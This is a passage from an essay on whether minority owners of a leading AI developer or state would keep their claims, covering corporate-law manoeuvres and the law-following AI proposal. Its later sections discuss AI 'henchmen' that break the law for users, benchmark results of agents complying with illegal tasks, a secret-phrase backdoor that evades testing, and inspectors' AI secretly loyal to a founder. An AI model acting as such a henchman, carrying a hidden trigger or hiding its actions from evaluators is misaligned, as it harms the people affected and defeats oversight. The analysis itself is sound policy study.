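Dividing the key protects the follower only if no unlocked copy exists elsewhere. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a two-terabyte portable drive. If the leader's developer trained the model before the members set up the lock, the members would have to trust the developer to have deleted every other copy.

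*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping a model's weights at a few physical sites from training onwards, with security that other countries can check. Protecting weights from foreign spies is already difficult. Divided control is harder because the security must also work against the government that has jurisdiction over the sites, and perhaps against the developer's own staff.

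The leader could also train a replacement, since it would still have the data, the researchers and most of the chips. If the original training run took 90 days on the whole cluster, then at the growth rate assumed above, the same run would take 36 days after one year and about 14 days after two. The members' veto over one set of weights would therefore delay the leader less every year, unless the hardware also let them block new training runs.

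### When followers use the veto

A veto is valuable to a follower because using it hurts the leader. For the same reason, followers can use it for extortion. Suppose a jointly owned AGI project earns $100 billion a year, or about $274 million a day. The leader owns 52%, and three followers with 2% each refuse to unlock the model until they get a larger share. The leader loses about $142 million a day, while the three followers together lose about $16 million. The followers can probably hold out longer, and customers who depend on the model would suffer in the meantime.

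The members could agree that approved models would keep running during a dispute, and that only new models and new uses would need three approvals. Hospitals and power companies could then rely on the service. But a leader with a very capable approved model could stop paying the followers and keep using it. The agreement would need an exception for cases where the leader had not paid the followers their shares, with arbitrators deciding whether it had defaulted. A leader that expected followers to abuse the exception would refuse to sign, and a leader that planned to default would also refuse and give the same reason.

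## Would owners still be paid after one party pulls far ahead?

A share is worth only what the company and the courts let its owner collect, whereas a chip in the follower's own data centre works regardless of what the leader decides. Since late 2024, economists, AI researchers and bloggers have argued about whether owners would still collect anything once AI can do nearly all work.

Trammell and Patel (2025) note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that owners of capital in rich countries have historically received 20 to 40% of national income and workers the rest. Building more machines has tended to raise wages, because machines need people to run them. They expect capable robots and AI to end this pattern, so that almost all income would go to owners. On that forecast, a stake in an AI company would matter more than any asset does today, so much depends on whether its owners would still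 be paid.

The forecast assumes that property rights survive. Mowshowitz's reply, *Dos Capital*, lists the essay's unstated assumptions, including that humans keep most of the capital and that everyone respects private property indefinitely, on any scale. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, found it odd to imagine such capable AI under the property laws of 2025. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel explicitly writes that humanity's whole stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving.

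### Why a leader might keep paying

Guive Assadi makes the most detailed case that property rights would last. *The case for AI property rights* is about whether AIs would rob humans, but most of its argument also applies to a party that pulls far ahead and its shareholders. All the private and state property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would fear being next, and would stop working and investing. His example of this is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned the peasants' crops. Industrial output fell by about 80%, although there was also a civil war.

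In a podcast interview, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Daniel Filan objected that people's fear of losing their property matters only if those people do useful work. Russia's factories stopped because Russians stopped working in them. If AIs did all the work, they could take the property of idle humans and leave productive AIs alone. Assadi answered that every AI can expect a newer one to replace it, so each would expect to be treated as the humans were.

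A similar fear could restrain a leading company, since an investor it favours today may be out of favour in five years. But the fear restrains the company only if other investors think the same could happen to them. When Congress forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell, an American pension fund had little reason to worry about its own shares. A leader that takes only from foreigners, or only from one hostile country, can keep most of its investors calm.

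Assadi's historical cases also offer less reassurance to shareholders than to humanity as a whole. He notes that conquerors seldom took everything. The royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, because the conquerors found them useful in governing. President Jefferson hoped to teach Native American tribes modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and then press them to sell the rest. Assadi calls this plan unjust but economically rational. President Jackson abandoned it and drove the Cherokees out, which Assadi considers a mistake because it taught other tribes not to trust American offers. These cases suggest that a leader might take most of a follower's stake even if it acts rationally, and all of it if it doesn't.

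Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which each AI has only a small chance of seizing something, say 0.5%, but the first seizure makes the next one easier. With 200 such AIs, the chance that at least one seizes something is about 63%.

The blogger Scott Alexander offers a different reason for confidence, which is that leaders are owners too. He was replying to *On Owning Galaxies*, a forum post that describes property rights as entries in government databases, which governments already ignore. The post raises the question of whether a chief executive who had made a powerful AI loyal to himself would step down because the board had a legal right to remove him. Alexander thinks such an executive would struggle to make the AI loyal in the first place, because he would have to replace his safety staff with loyal but highly competent people and retrain the models over several months,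 without anyone telling the government. He also thinks the executives and officials who would have to cooperate are rich and have an interest in preserving the present order, and that nobody would have time to design another one.

This is a good argument against a secret coup. It applies much less to outside shareholders, because an insider can respect property in general and still want a larger share of one company. A founder who owns 2% of a $2 trillion developer has $40 billion. If the same business belonged to a company he owned outright, he would have fifty times as much. Even in *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander recommends, the rich rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs", according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*.

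Small claims may survive because they cost little to honor. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, is pessimistic about ordinary people's power but not about their living standards. He calculates that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before giving away 1% of it would provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth. In an economy that doubles every few months, this would take a few years.

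The calculation supports fixed payments much better than percentages. A percentage, like the promised tenth in the opening example, becomes more tempting to withhold as the leader's gains grow. Whether the leader would miss the money depends on what it wants. One reader of L Rudolf L's essay doubted that anyone could enjoy a whole planet much more than half of one, and another replied that the extra resources would matter if they let him live twice as long. A leader with a close rival would miss the money most, because the rival could be spending the same sum on chips.

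### Legal power and actual power

L Rudolf L argues that states have treated their people relatively well since the industrial revolution because a strong state needed skilled workers, customers with money, and soldiers who would obey. If an important industry went on strike, the government had to listen. Once AI can run the economy and the army, the government no longer has to listen, and he expects competition between states to shift spending from people to the AIs that keep the state strong.

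In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a theory of how people can protect themselves when they know their power will fade. They distinguish legal power, which comes from institutions such as elections, from actual power, which comes from what a group can do with its numbers, money or weapons. In their model, poor citizens can occasionally threaten a revolution. The rich promise to share their income, but the citizens, who face the same commitment problem as a follower, don't believe them. The rich therefore give them the vote, which lets the citizens tax the rich even after the threat of revolution has faded.

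A follower that asks for shares instead of a promise is making the same exchange, using its temporary actual power to get legal power that may last longer. But Acemoglu and Robinson also explain that the rich can take the vote back in a coup if they later have enough actual power. Argentina introduced secret and compulsory voting for men in 1912, and the army overthrew its elected government in 1930. Citizens who lose the vote can hope to organise again, but a follower may never recover its bargaining power once the leader no longer needs it.

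Trammell and Patel dispute that people would become powerless when their work loses its value. They suggest that power may come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce, and that AI could spread the ability to destroy widely, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. They think a society could, with some imagination, preserve enough of this power for ordinary people to demand a say. They compare this to going to the gym after physical work has disappeared.

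Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), replied in the comments that biological weapons mostly endanger people, so a state that ran on machines would have little to fear from them but would have a reason to watch its population closely or to want a smaller one. Kulveit's argument seems stronger, at least for investors, because a pension fund can't threaten anyone with a virus, and a country that did so would invite an attack.

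Shareholders have always depended on other people to enforce their rights. They need staff to follow the board's instructions, which OpenAI's staff declined to do in 2023, and police officers to enforce court orders if a company refuses to comply. A company's need for money from lenders and new investors restrains it more directly. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year and spends $300 billion. It has to raise $200 billion every year, so cheating one large shareholder could cost it more than it gained. If its income rises to $400 billion, it no longer needs to raise anything, and the restraint disappears without any change in the law. AI workers and AI-run security would similarly weaken the restraints that depend on staff and police.

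### Emptying a claim without cancelling it

A leader can keep most of the money without seizing anyone's shares. The table lists four methods that look lawful and the protection available against them in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated.

| Method | What the owner still has | Protection today | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing new shares | The same number of shares in a larger total | Directors must act loyally and in good faith | Owners have no right to buy the new shares unless the charter or a contract grants one |
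| Changing the charter | Shares with weaker rights | A class votes separately if the change harms its special rights | Rights common to all shareholders don't count as special |
| Raising taxes | Shares that pay less | None in company law | The legislature decides |
| Moving the business | Shares in an emptier company | Courts can make a controlling owner return what it took | The owner has to discover the move and prove it was unfair |

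New shares harm existing owners only when the buyers underpay, as the OpenAI Foundation's position showed. Charter changes can be harder to resist. Fox and Snap both changed their charters so that shareholders could no longer claim damages from senior officers for carelessness. Owners of non-voting shares argued that they should have had a separate vote, but in 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them because the right to sue belonged to all shareholders, not just their class. A public fund with non-voting shares in an AI developer could lose the same right without getting a vote.

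Foreign owners' claims are especially easy to tax away. The United States withholds 30% of dividends paid to most foreign investors unless a treaty sets a lower rate. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have added up to 20 percentage points for investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. At the highest rate, a fund due $10 billion in dividends would have received $5 billion instead of $7 billion. Congress dropped the provision after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from part of a global minimum tax.

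### A 10% stake that falls to $40 billion

Moving the business to another company can do the most damage to outside owners. In a hypothetical case, a developer is worth $2 trillion and an outside fund owns 10% of it, or $200 billion. The founder owns 30% of the shares and controls most of the votes. He sets up a second company that he wholly owns. Over two years, the second company hires the developer's best researchers, licenses the model weights for a small fee, and trains the next model on chips the developer had reserved for itself.

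Eventually 80% of the value is in the founder's company. The developer is worth $400 billion and the fund's stake $40 billion, although the fund still owns 10% and can vote all its shares. The founder's stake in the developer has also fallen, from $600 billion to $120 billion. But he now has a $1.6 trillion company of his own, so he is $1.12 trillion richer. The other shareholders together are poorer by the same amount.

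The transfer would be harmless if the founder's company paid the fair price of $1.6 trillion in cash, because the developer would be worth as much as before. If the price were only $400 billion, the fund's stake in the developer would fall to $80 billion.

Yahoo faced a similar problem with the Chinese company Alibaba, of which it owned about 43%. In 2010, Alibaba's payment business, Alipay, moved to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Yahoo told its investors in May 2011 that it had learned of the move only that March. Alibaba replied that its board had discussed the move in 2009, and that Chinese rules on foreign ownership of payment companies required it. A settlement in July 2011 entitled Alibaba to 37.5% of Alipay's value if the business was listed or sold, with a minimum of $2 billion and a maximum of $6 billion. Later agreements improved the terms, and Alibaba eventually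 received a third of the company that owned Alipay. Yahoo had kept all its shares, a board seat and considerable bargaining power, but it still had to negotiate to get back part of what it had owned.

Shareholders have already made the same complaint about AI. In 2024, some Tesla investors sued Elon Musk in Delaware, alleging that he had founded xAI to compete with Tesla's AI work and had diverted Tesla's staff and chips to xAI.

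### What a court could restore

Delaware law forbids this in principle. Directors and controlling shareholders owe the company a duty of loyalty and may not take for themselves an opportunity that belongs to it. In the leading case, Charles Guth, the president of a confectionery company called Loft, acquired Pepsi-Cola for himself in 1931 and used Loft's money and staff to build it up. In 1939 the Delaware Supreme Court made him hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft.

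When a controlling owner is on both sides of a deal, the owner normally has to prove in court that the process and the price were fair. Delaware's courts used to let the owner avoid this test only if both independent directors and a majority of the disinterested shareholders approved the deal. Since March 2025, Delaware law has required only one of these approvals for most such deals. If the founder in the example persuaded a committee of independent directors that the licence fee was reasonable, the fund would have a much weaker case.

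The fund would usually sue on the company's behalf, so any money would go to the developer. If the court restored the full $1.6 trillion, the fund's stake would return to $200 billion. A judge might instead award the developer only $100 billion, which is what outsiders thought the weights were worth on the day of the licence. The fund's stake would then rise only to $50 billion. An order like the one against Guth avoids the valuation problem because it transfers the new company itself.

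There may also be no single deal to challenge. California, where most of the researchers work, bans nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Old weights lose value quickly, so the founder could leave them where they are and train the next model elsewhere. Delaware also lets a company give up its claim to certain business opportunities in advance, and investors who haven't read the charter may not know that the company has done so.

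A follower could ask for better terms while the developer still wants its money or chips. The most useful term might be a right to swap the follower's shares for the same percentage of any related company that uses the developer's weights, staff or computers. The follower could then keep its share of the value if the founder moved that value to such a company. A court would still have to be willing and able to enforce the right.

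Courts can't help owners recover value that their company loses through ordinary competition. Beren Millidge argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that humans might not stay in control of a competitive AI economy even if they owned all the capital at the start. Kulveit cites two of the essay's reasons: new technologies create new kinds of capital, which old owners don't automatically share in, and AIs would know more than humans about which investments were good. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, already hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, according to Trammell and Patel.

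The developers might not keep the gains either. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that AI's share of output could rise sharply and then fall as shortages of physical capital, such as computers and robots, limit growth. A follower with shares only in AI developers would then miss much of the later gains. The same paper predicts that humans and AIs can accumulate capital side by side, but only as long as the AIs respect human property.

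### Sudden leads and slow ones

Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses everybody else. It would need no investors or trading partners, so it would have nothing to lose by frightening them. He judges the risk from what economists call *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort behind it doubles. AIs that improve AI would speed up their own progress if *r* is above 1, but their progress would gradually die out if it is below 1. Based on recent evidence, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that *r* is above 1. But he puts the chance of a sudden burst of progress at only 5 to 10%, because it would have to rely on existing chips and on data that the AIs produced themselves.

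If one party suddenly pulls ahead, the main problem for shareholders is that courts are slow. A Delaware lawsuit can take years, and Iran waited twelve years for its money from Eurodif. A leader that became unassailable in six months could ignore the judgment when it came. The one advantage is that insiders would have had little time to move the business out of the company, so the share register would still show who owned the business, if the law survived at all.

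A slow lead gives owners time to sell, sue or demand new terms. Assadi thinks it would also make AIs dependent on the existing legal system, since they would work, trade and save within it for years. *Gradual Disempowerment* is much less optimistic, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden leap in capabilities, as each institution found machines more useful. Owners could lose out the same way. A share issue one year, a new charter the next and a licence to a related company the year after might each look like normal business, and the time limit for challenging the first might expire before anyone noticed the pattern.

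*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual accounts for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. If unemployment or unrest interrupted that advance, the leader would need workers, lenders and voters again, and owners would recover some of their bargaining power.

### When the leader is a company, and when it is a state

A company that pulls ahead is still subject to a government, which has its own reasons to stop insiders from moving the business. If the founder's new company in the example were abroad, the United States could lose its 21% tax on most of the profits, so the tax authorities and the outside fund would both want to stop the move. This protection depends on the government remaining stronger than the company. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but serious case in which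 AGI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down. A court order against the leading company would then be hard to enforce.

When the leader is a state, shareholders cannot rely on the government to protect their claims. The state can rewrite company law, tax dividends or forbid foreign ownership, and its courts will normally apply the new law. Domestic owners can at least vote against the government.

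A leading state could reduce foreign owners' returns without bad intentions. Trammell and Patel argue that a high and progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing without limit, and they expect voters to accept it more easily once nobody's income depends on hard work. They would like countries to coordinate such a tax, but a leading state could impose one alone and spend the proceeds at home. A foreign government that had bought shares to secure its people's portion of the gains would then be paying for the leader's welfare state. If the leader were the United States, Congress could override a tax treaty that promised that government a lower rate, as it can other treaties.

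## Law-following AI as a protection for owners' legal rights

Owners' rights depend partly on employees who refuse illegal orders. An accountant may decline to falsify the books because she could go to prison, and a security manager may obey a judge instead of his boss. If AI agents take over such jobs, owners keep this protection only if the agents also refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that the law require such refusals in high-stakes settings. The agents would serve their users loyally but would not commit serious breaches of the law for them.

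### Henchmen and law-following agents

The proposal concerns future agents that can do anything a skilled person can do at a computer. If such an agent were designed only to be loyal, it would break the law whenever this served its user. O'Keefe and colleagues call this an "AI henchman". It would still obey many laws to avoid attracting the police, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But it would not fear prison or testify against its user in return for a lighter sentence, and the user could erase its memory. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to prefer henchmen, since legal limits reduce what an agent can do for its user.

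Older proposals for law-abiding machines usually involved translating a few specific laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI models can already read and reason about legal texts, and future agents could keep up with changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. The law could therefore place duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights.

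O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law already expects people who act for others to refuse to break it. A legal agent, such as an employee, has no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction. Directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their duty to it, and soldiers must refuse some unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about government use of AI. A would-be dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and officials, but could manage without it if AI henchmen did their work.

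Replacing a person with an AI agent can also leave a victim with nobody to sue. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. But an AI warden isn't a "person" under the relevant statute, and the state itself may be immune. Minority shareholders would be better off because they could still sue the controller and the company, but they would lose the employees who might have testified for them.

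### Duties and enforcement

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch possible duties for people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. Developers would have to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law. Knowingly possessing an agent that doesn't would be an offence, with some exceptions. Anyone who deployed such an agent would be liable even if they hadn't been careless, and anyone who knowingly used one would also be liable.

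Courts could enforce these duties through damages or fines after an agent breaks the law. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because agents may hide what they did, victims may struggle to prove what caused their losses, and some companies won't be able to pay. For high-stakes uses, they propose testing agents beforehand and allowing only those that reach a minimum score. They also suggest ways to make henchmen less useful. Courts could cancel contracts that a henchman obtained by deceit, the government's own agents could refuse to deal with uncertified agents, and AI chips could be designed not to run them.

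The law-following AI proposal most strongly supports advance testing for agents that hold government power. It leaves open whether to require private companies to do such testing, since that could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. The proposal is therefore least settled in the area that covers minority shareholders in an AI developer.

### Three orders from a founder

The founder who moved a $2 trillion developer's business into his own company controls most of the developer's votes, and an outside fund owns 10% of the developer's shares. Suppose the fund has sued and a Delaware judge has ordered the developer to stop sending model weights to the founder's company until the trial. AI agents run the developer's accounts and computer systems, and the founder gives them three orders.

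He first tells them to move $40 billion of chips to a foreign subsidiary and leave the transfer out of the shareholder report. A law-following agent would treat these as separate requests. Moving the chips may be lawful, so the agent checks whether the board approved the transfer and what the subsidiary will pay. Hiding it from investors would be fraud, so the agent refuses to write the false report and offers to write an accurate one. If the auditors ask where the chips are, it doesn't lie to them. But the proposal is mainly about refusing illegal requests, so the agent wouldn't necessarily warn the fund.

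Next, the founder tells the agents to keep sending the weights despite the judge's order. The agents stop the transfer. The founder may sincerely believe the judge is wrong, and the agents can help him write an appeal, but they send nothing more until a court lifts the order.

Finally, he tells them to cancel the computer access of two directors who have been asking about the chips. The directors have a legal right to see the company's records, so the agent refuses. It could suspend one director's login if a hacker had stolen the password, as long as the director could get the records another way.

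The agent should also refuse without attacking the founder. In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, the blogger hadad (2026) objects to agents that lock people out of their own systems or leave notes to stop other copies from finishing a task. In hadad's view, an agent should stop and say so, and the company that provides it should decide whether to close the account or notify the authorities. This makes sense for most users, and if an agent could lock out a company's controller, anyone able to forge a court order could use it to do so. But the founder in this example also controls the company that provides the agent, so nobody there is likely to report him.

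He can still look for people to do what the agents won't, but he would need staff with the right passwords, and each of them could refuse, resign or testify.

### What the agent would allow after a vote

The founder has enough votes to achieve much of this lawfully.

| Order | What the agent refuses now | What the founder could do first | What the agent would then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the chips | Writing a false report | Get independent directors to approve the sale, and disclose it | Move the chips |
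| Ignore the judge | Sending more weights | Win an appeal, or get the law changed and the order lifted | Resume sending them |
| Cut off the directors | Cancelling their access while they are in office | Vote them off the board, if the charter lets him | Cancel their access the same day |

If the board cooperated, the founder could also amend the charter so that the developer gave up its claim to certain business opportunities. The agents would then help his own company pursue them. To refuse, an agent would have to conclude that the amendment itself breached the founder's duty to the other shareholders, a question that a court might take years to decide.

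The protection also depends on which laws the agent must follow. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the full list open, but they consider central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers injuries to others, much more important than niche areas. Criminal law would cover a fraudulent report and probably defiance of a judge. However, the manoeuvres that cost the fund $160 billion in the original example fall mainly under company law, and an agent that followed only the core laws might help with all of them. To protect owners, the list would have to include the duties that directors and controllers owe to shareholders.

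The agents' legal duties would also have to include contracts if they are to keep promises like the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe helped to design. An agent with a duty to honour contracts could calculate that a signatory owed $488 billion and pay it on the due date. O'Keefe and colleagues mention in a footnote that law-following AI might make private contracts and treaties cheaper to enforce. But since the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, even an agent that carefully followed the law might accept an instruction to withhold the money until a judge ordered payment.

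Law-following agents would give foreign owners less protection against a state. If Congress passed a law transferring all foreign-owned shares in AI companies to the Treasury, the agents that kept the share registers would make the transfer, though they might insist that the Treasury pay compensation, as the Fifth Amendment requires.

### How agents behave when the task is illegal

The Aithos Research Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, gave AI models simulated office jobs that they couldn't complete without breaking European Union law. The tasks included selling extra services to vulnerable customers, inferring employees' emotions from their emails, collecting personal data from mobile phone customers, and booking appointments without telling the receptionist that the caller was AI. Raconteur's *AI agents ‘consistently’ violate EU law* reports how often each model complied with the law.

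| Model | Developer | Complied with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 46% |
| GPT 5.5 | OpenAI | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 10% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 7% |

No model refused to exploit elderly customers or to infer employees' emotions. Many agents did the task even after raising ethical concerns about it. These tests covered data protection and AI rules, and an agent might be more careful about openly defying a judge. Developers have since released newer models. But the gap between 54% and 7% means that a founder could get a very different answer by choosing a different model.

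A founder could also keep repeating an illegal order. If an AI agent refused 99% of the time and each attempt were independent, he would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models under several kinds of pressure to violate a regulation. Compliance differed by 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions. Financial incentives, managers' demands, pressure from employees and information about what competitors did each caused large failures. Writing the rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, was not enough by itself to make an agent comply.

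Telling an agent the penalty for a violation could make matters worse, because the agent might treat the fine as a price worth paying. O'Keefe and colleagues compare a henchman to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only to avoid the consequences. Such an agent would cheat owners once the gains were large enough, like a leader weighing what it would gain or lose by breaking its promise.

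Other tests check whether agents break the law without anyone asking them to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives agents harmless requests that could lead to unlawful actions, then compares their actions with a checklist based on EU legislation. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tended to prioritize finishing the task over complying with American copyright law.

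Asking models about their attitude to the law is weaker evidence. Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026) describes a study by Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt, who adapted a well-known survey on why people obey the law and gave it to nine models. The answers may help explain why some models comply, but a model that claims to respect court orders may still ignore one while doing a task.

### What developers tell their models

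Developers already publish rules about legality for their AI models. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which instructs models to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions or produce illegal content. Anthropic's 2023 constitution instructed Claude to choose the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity".

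OpenAI's rule was a flat prohibition, while Anthropic's was a preference among several responses. Anthropic's rule also covered manipulation, which is often legal. As written, it could therefore discourage Claude from helping a founder mislead shareholders before a vote, even if he told no provable lie. Neither rule addressed seizing power. A ban on illegal acts would cover an armed coup, but not a founder gaining control of a company through valid votes.

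Published rules don't guarantee that AI models will follow them. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it unclear how well the companies' models followed the law, and the later Aithos tests give little reassurance. A developer can also rewrite its rules, and publishing them doesn't prove that the models it uses internally follow them.

### Unclear and unjust laws

An agent that refuses illegal orders has to decide what is illegal. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, imagines an American general who orders an AI-run army corps to occupy the Capitol. The general shows the AI a genuine memorandum from the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. The memorandum declares the deployment lawful, but the AI finds its reasoning unsound and doesn't know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. If the AI defers, it may help with a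 coup, but refusing would put its own judgment above that of an official legal authority. Similarly, a founder could show an AI an opinion from the company's lawyer saying that the judge's order doesn't cover the newest model.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might decide whether an act is legal by predicting how a court would rule. It would then give weight to the opinion of the founder's lawyer only to the extent that a judge would probably agree with it. In making this prediction, the agent couldn't count on the founder bribing the judge or hiding evidence, since these might change the verdict without making the act legal. This test would work fairly well for shareholders, whose disputes often reach court, but less well for government decisions that no court will review. The agent would also need some tolerance for legal risk, because one that refused every arguable transaction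 would be useless to a tax department.

Laws written for people may also fit AI agents badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that an act that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or scale, and that many laws depend on intent. The founder might divide the transfer of his developer's business into 10,000 small contracts and give each to a separate agent. Each agent would see an ordinary purchase without knowing the overall purpose. An agent that checked all the contracts together could prevent this, but the founder decides what each agent sees.

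Following the law can also lead to terrible results. In another of Davidson's cases, an AI system receives a lawful order to put an entire automated military under the control of one terminal. Whoever held the terminal, even a thief, could then use the whole force. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law, though imperfect, has more democratic legitimacy than values chosen by a developer, and that it need not be the only constraint on an agent. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post about the idea, argued that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. But the founder and the fund have opposite preferences, so an agent needs some rule for deciding between them.

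Two countries' laws can also conflict. Suppose AI agents had kept Nexperia's share register in November 2026. The Dutch court's administrator might have told them to record a sale of shares that the Chinese court had forbidden. If the agents followed the law of the country where the company was registered, they would obey the Dutch administrator. If each agent followed the law of the country where it ran, the company would stay divided. The first rule would usually favour a country that leads in AI, because its companies are registered at home. American agents, for example, would obey an American order to freeze a foreign fund's dividends, even if the fund's own country considered the order illegal.

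### Retraining the agent

The founder could also try to retrain the agent. Developers have to retrain their models to correct mistakes, so an agent that resisted retraining would be dangerous in other ways. Davidson notes that people want AI to submit to retraining, but that this can conflict with preventing harm. Retraining a model to be more obedient isn't generally a crime. A law-following agent might therefore help the founder create a henchman, unless the law prohibited developing or possessing one, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest it should.

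As Scott Alexander argued about secret coups, retraining takes months and a loyal team of experts. Other staff might notice, and the fund could go back to court. This safeguard will weaken if AI agents do more of the training. The founder might not need to retrain a model if he could run a less law-abiding one from another developer. Chips that ran only certified agents would prevent that if he couldn't buy other chips or control the certification.

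### How outsiders could check

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that officials should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power. Passing a test would be useful but limited evidence. If an agent broke no law in 3,000 independent trials, evaluators could be 95% confident that it would break the law less than about once in 1,000 similar situations. If a company's agents faced a million such situations a year, that rate would still allow up to about 1,000 violations.

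Such tests could miss deliberate deception. Someone at the developer might train a model to obey the law except when the founder used a secret phrase, and the model could pass every test that didn't include the phrase. To find this behavior, evaluators would probably need access to the training data and records of who changed the model, as well as time to study the model itself.

The company could also submit one model for testing and use another. Processors that show which software they are running could help an auditor detect this, but only if the auditor could check all the company's computers. The evaluators would also have to repeat their tests after every retraining, because it could change the agent's behaviour.

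### Who could guarantee it

Only the developer can build law-following behaviour into a model, and when the leader is an AI company, it is also the developer. The fund in the example would depend on the founder's own company to make agents that disobey him. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could check that company's work, but only while it let them.

A government could require the tests by law, send its own inspectors and prosecute a founder who evaded them. It would be independent of the company as long as it remained the stronger of the two. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that governments may need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted ones, because people alone won't be able to judge what very capable systems are doing. If the leading company also supplied the government's AI, and its models were secretly loyal to its founder, the founder might control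 both the agents and their inspectors. Buying the inspectors' AI from a competitor would reduce this risk, but a competitor far behind the leader might not have a good enough model.

When the leader is a state, its own regulators can't give foreign owners an independent guarantee, because they would work for the government that might want to take the shares. The agents would also obey whatever law that government passed. Foreign owners would need a treaty that let their own inspectors test the agents and approve changes to them. MacAskill's plan for a jointly owned AGI project partly meets this need by requiring a two-thirds majority to set limits on the values the AI follows. The leader could still shut out the inspectors, but the owners would then know that nobody was checking the agents that kept the share register.
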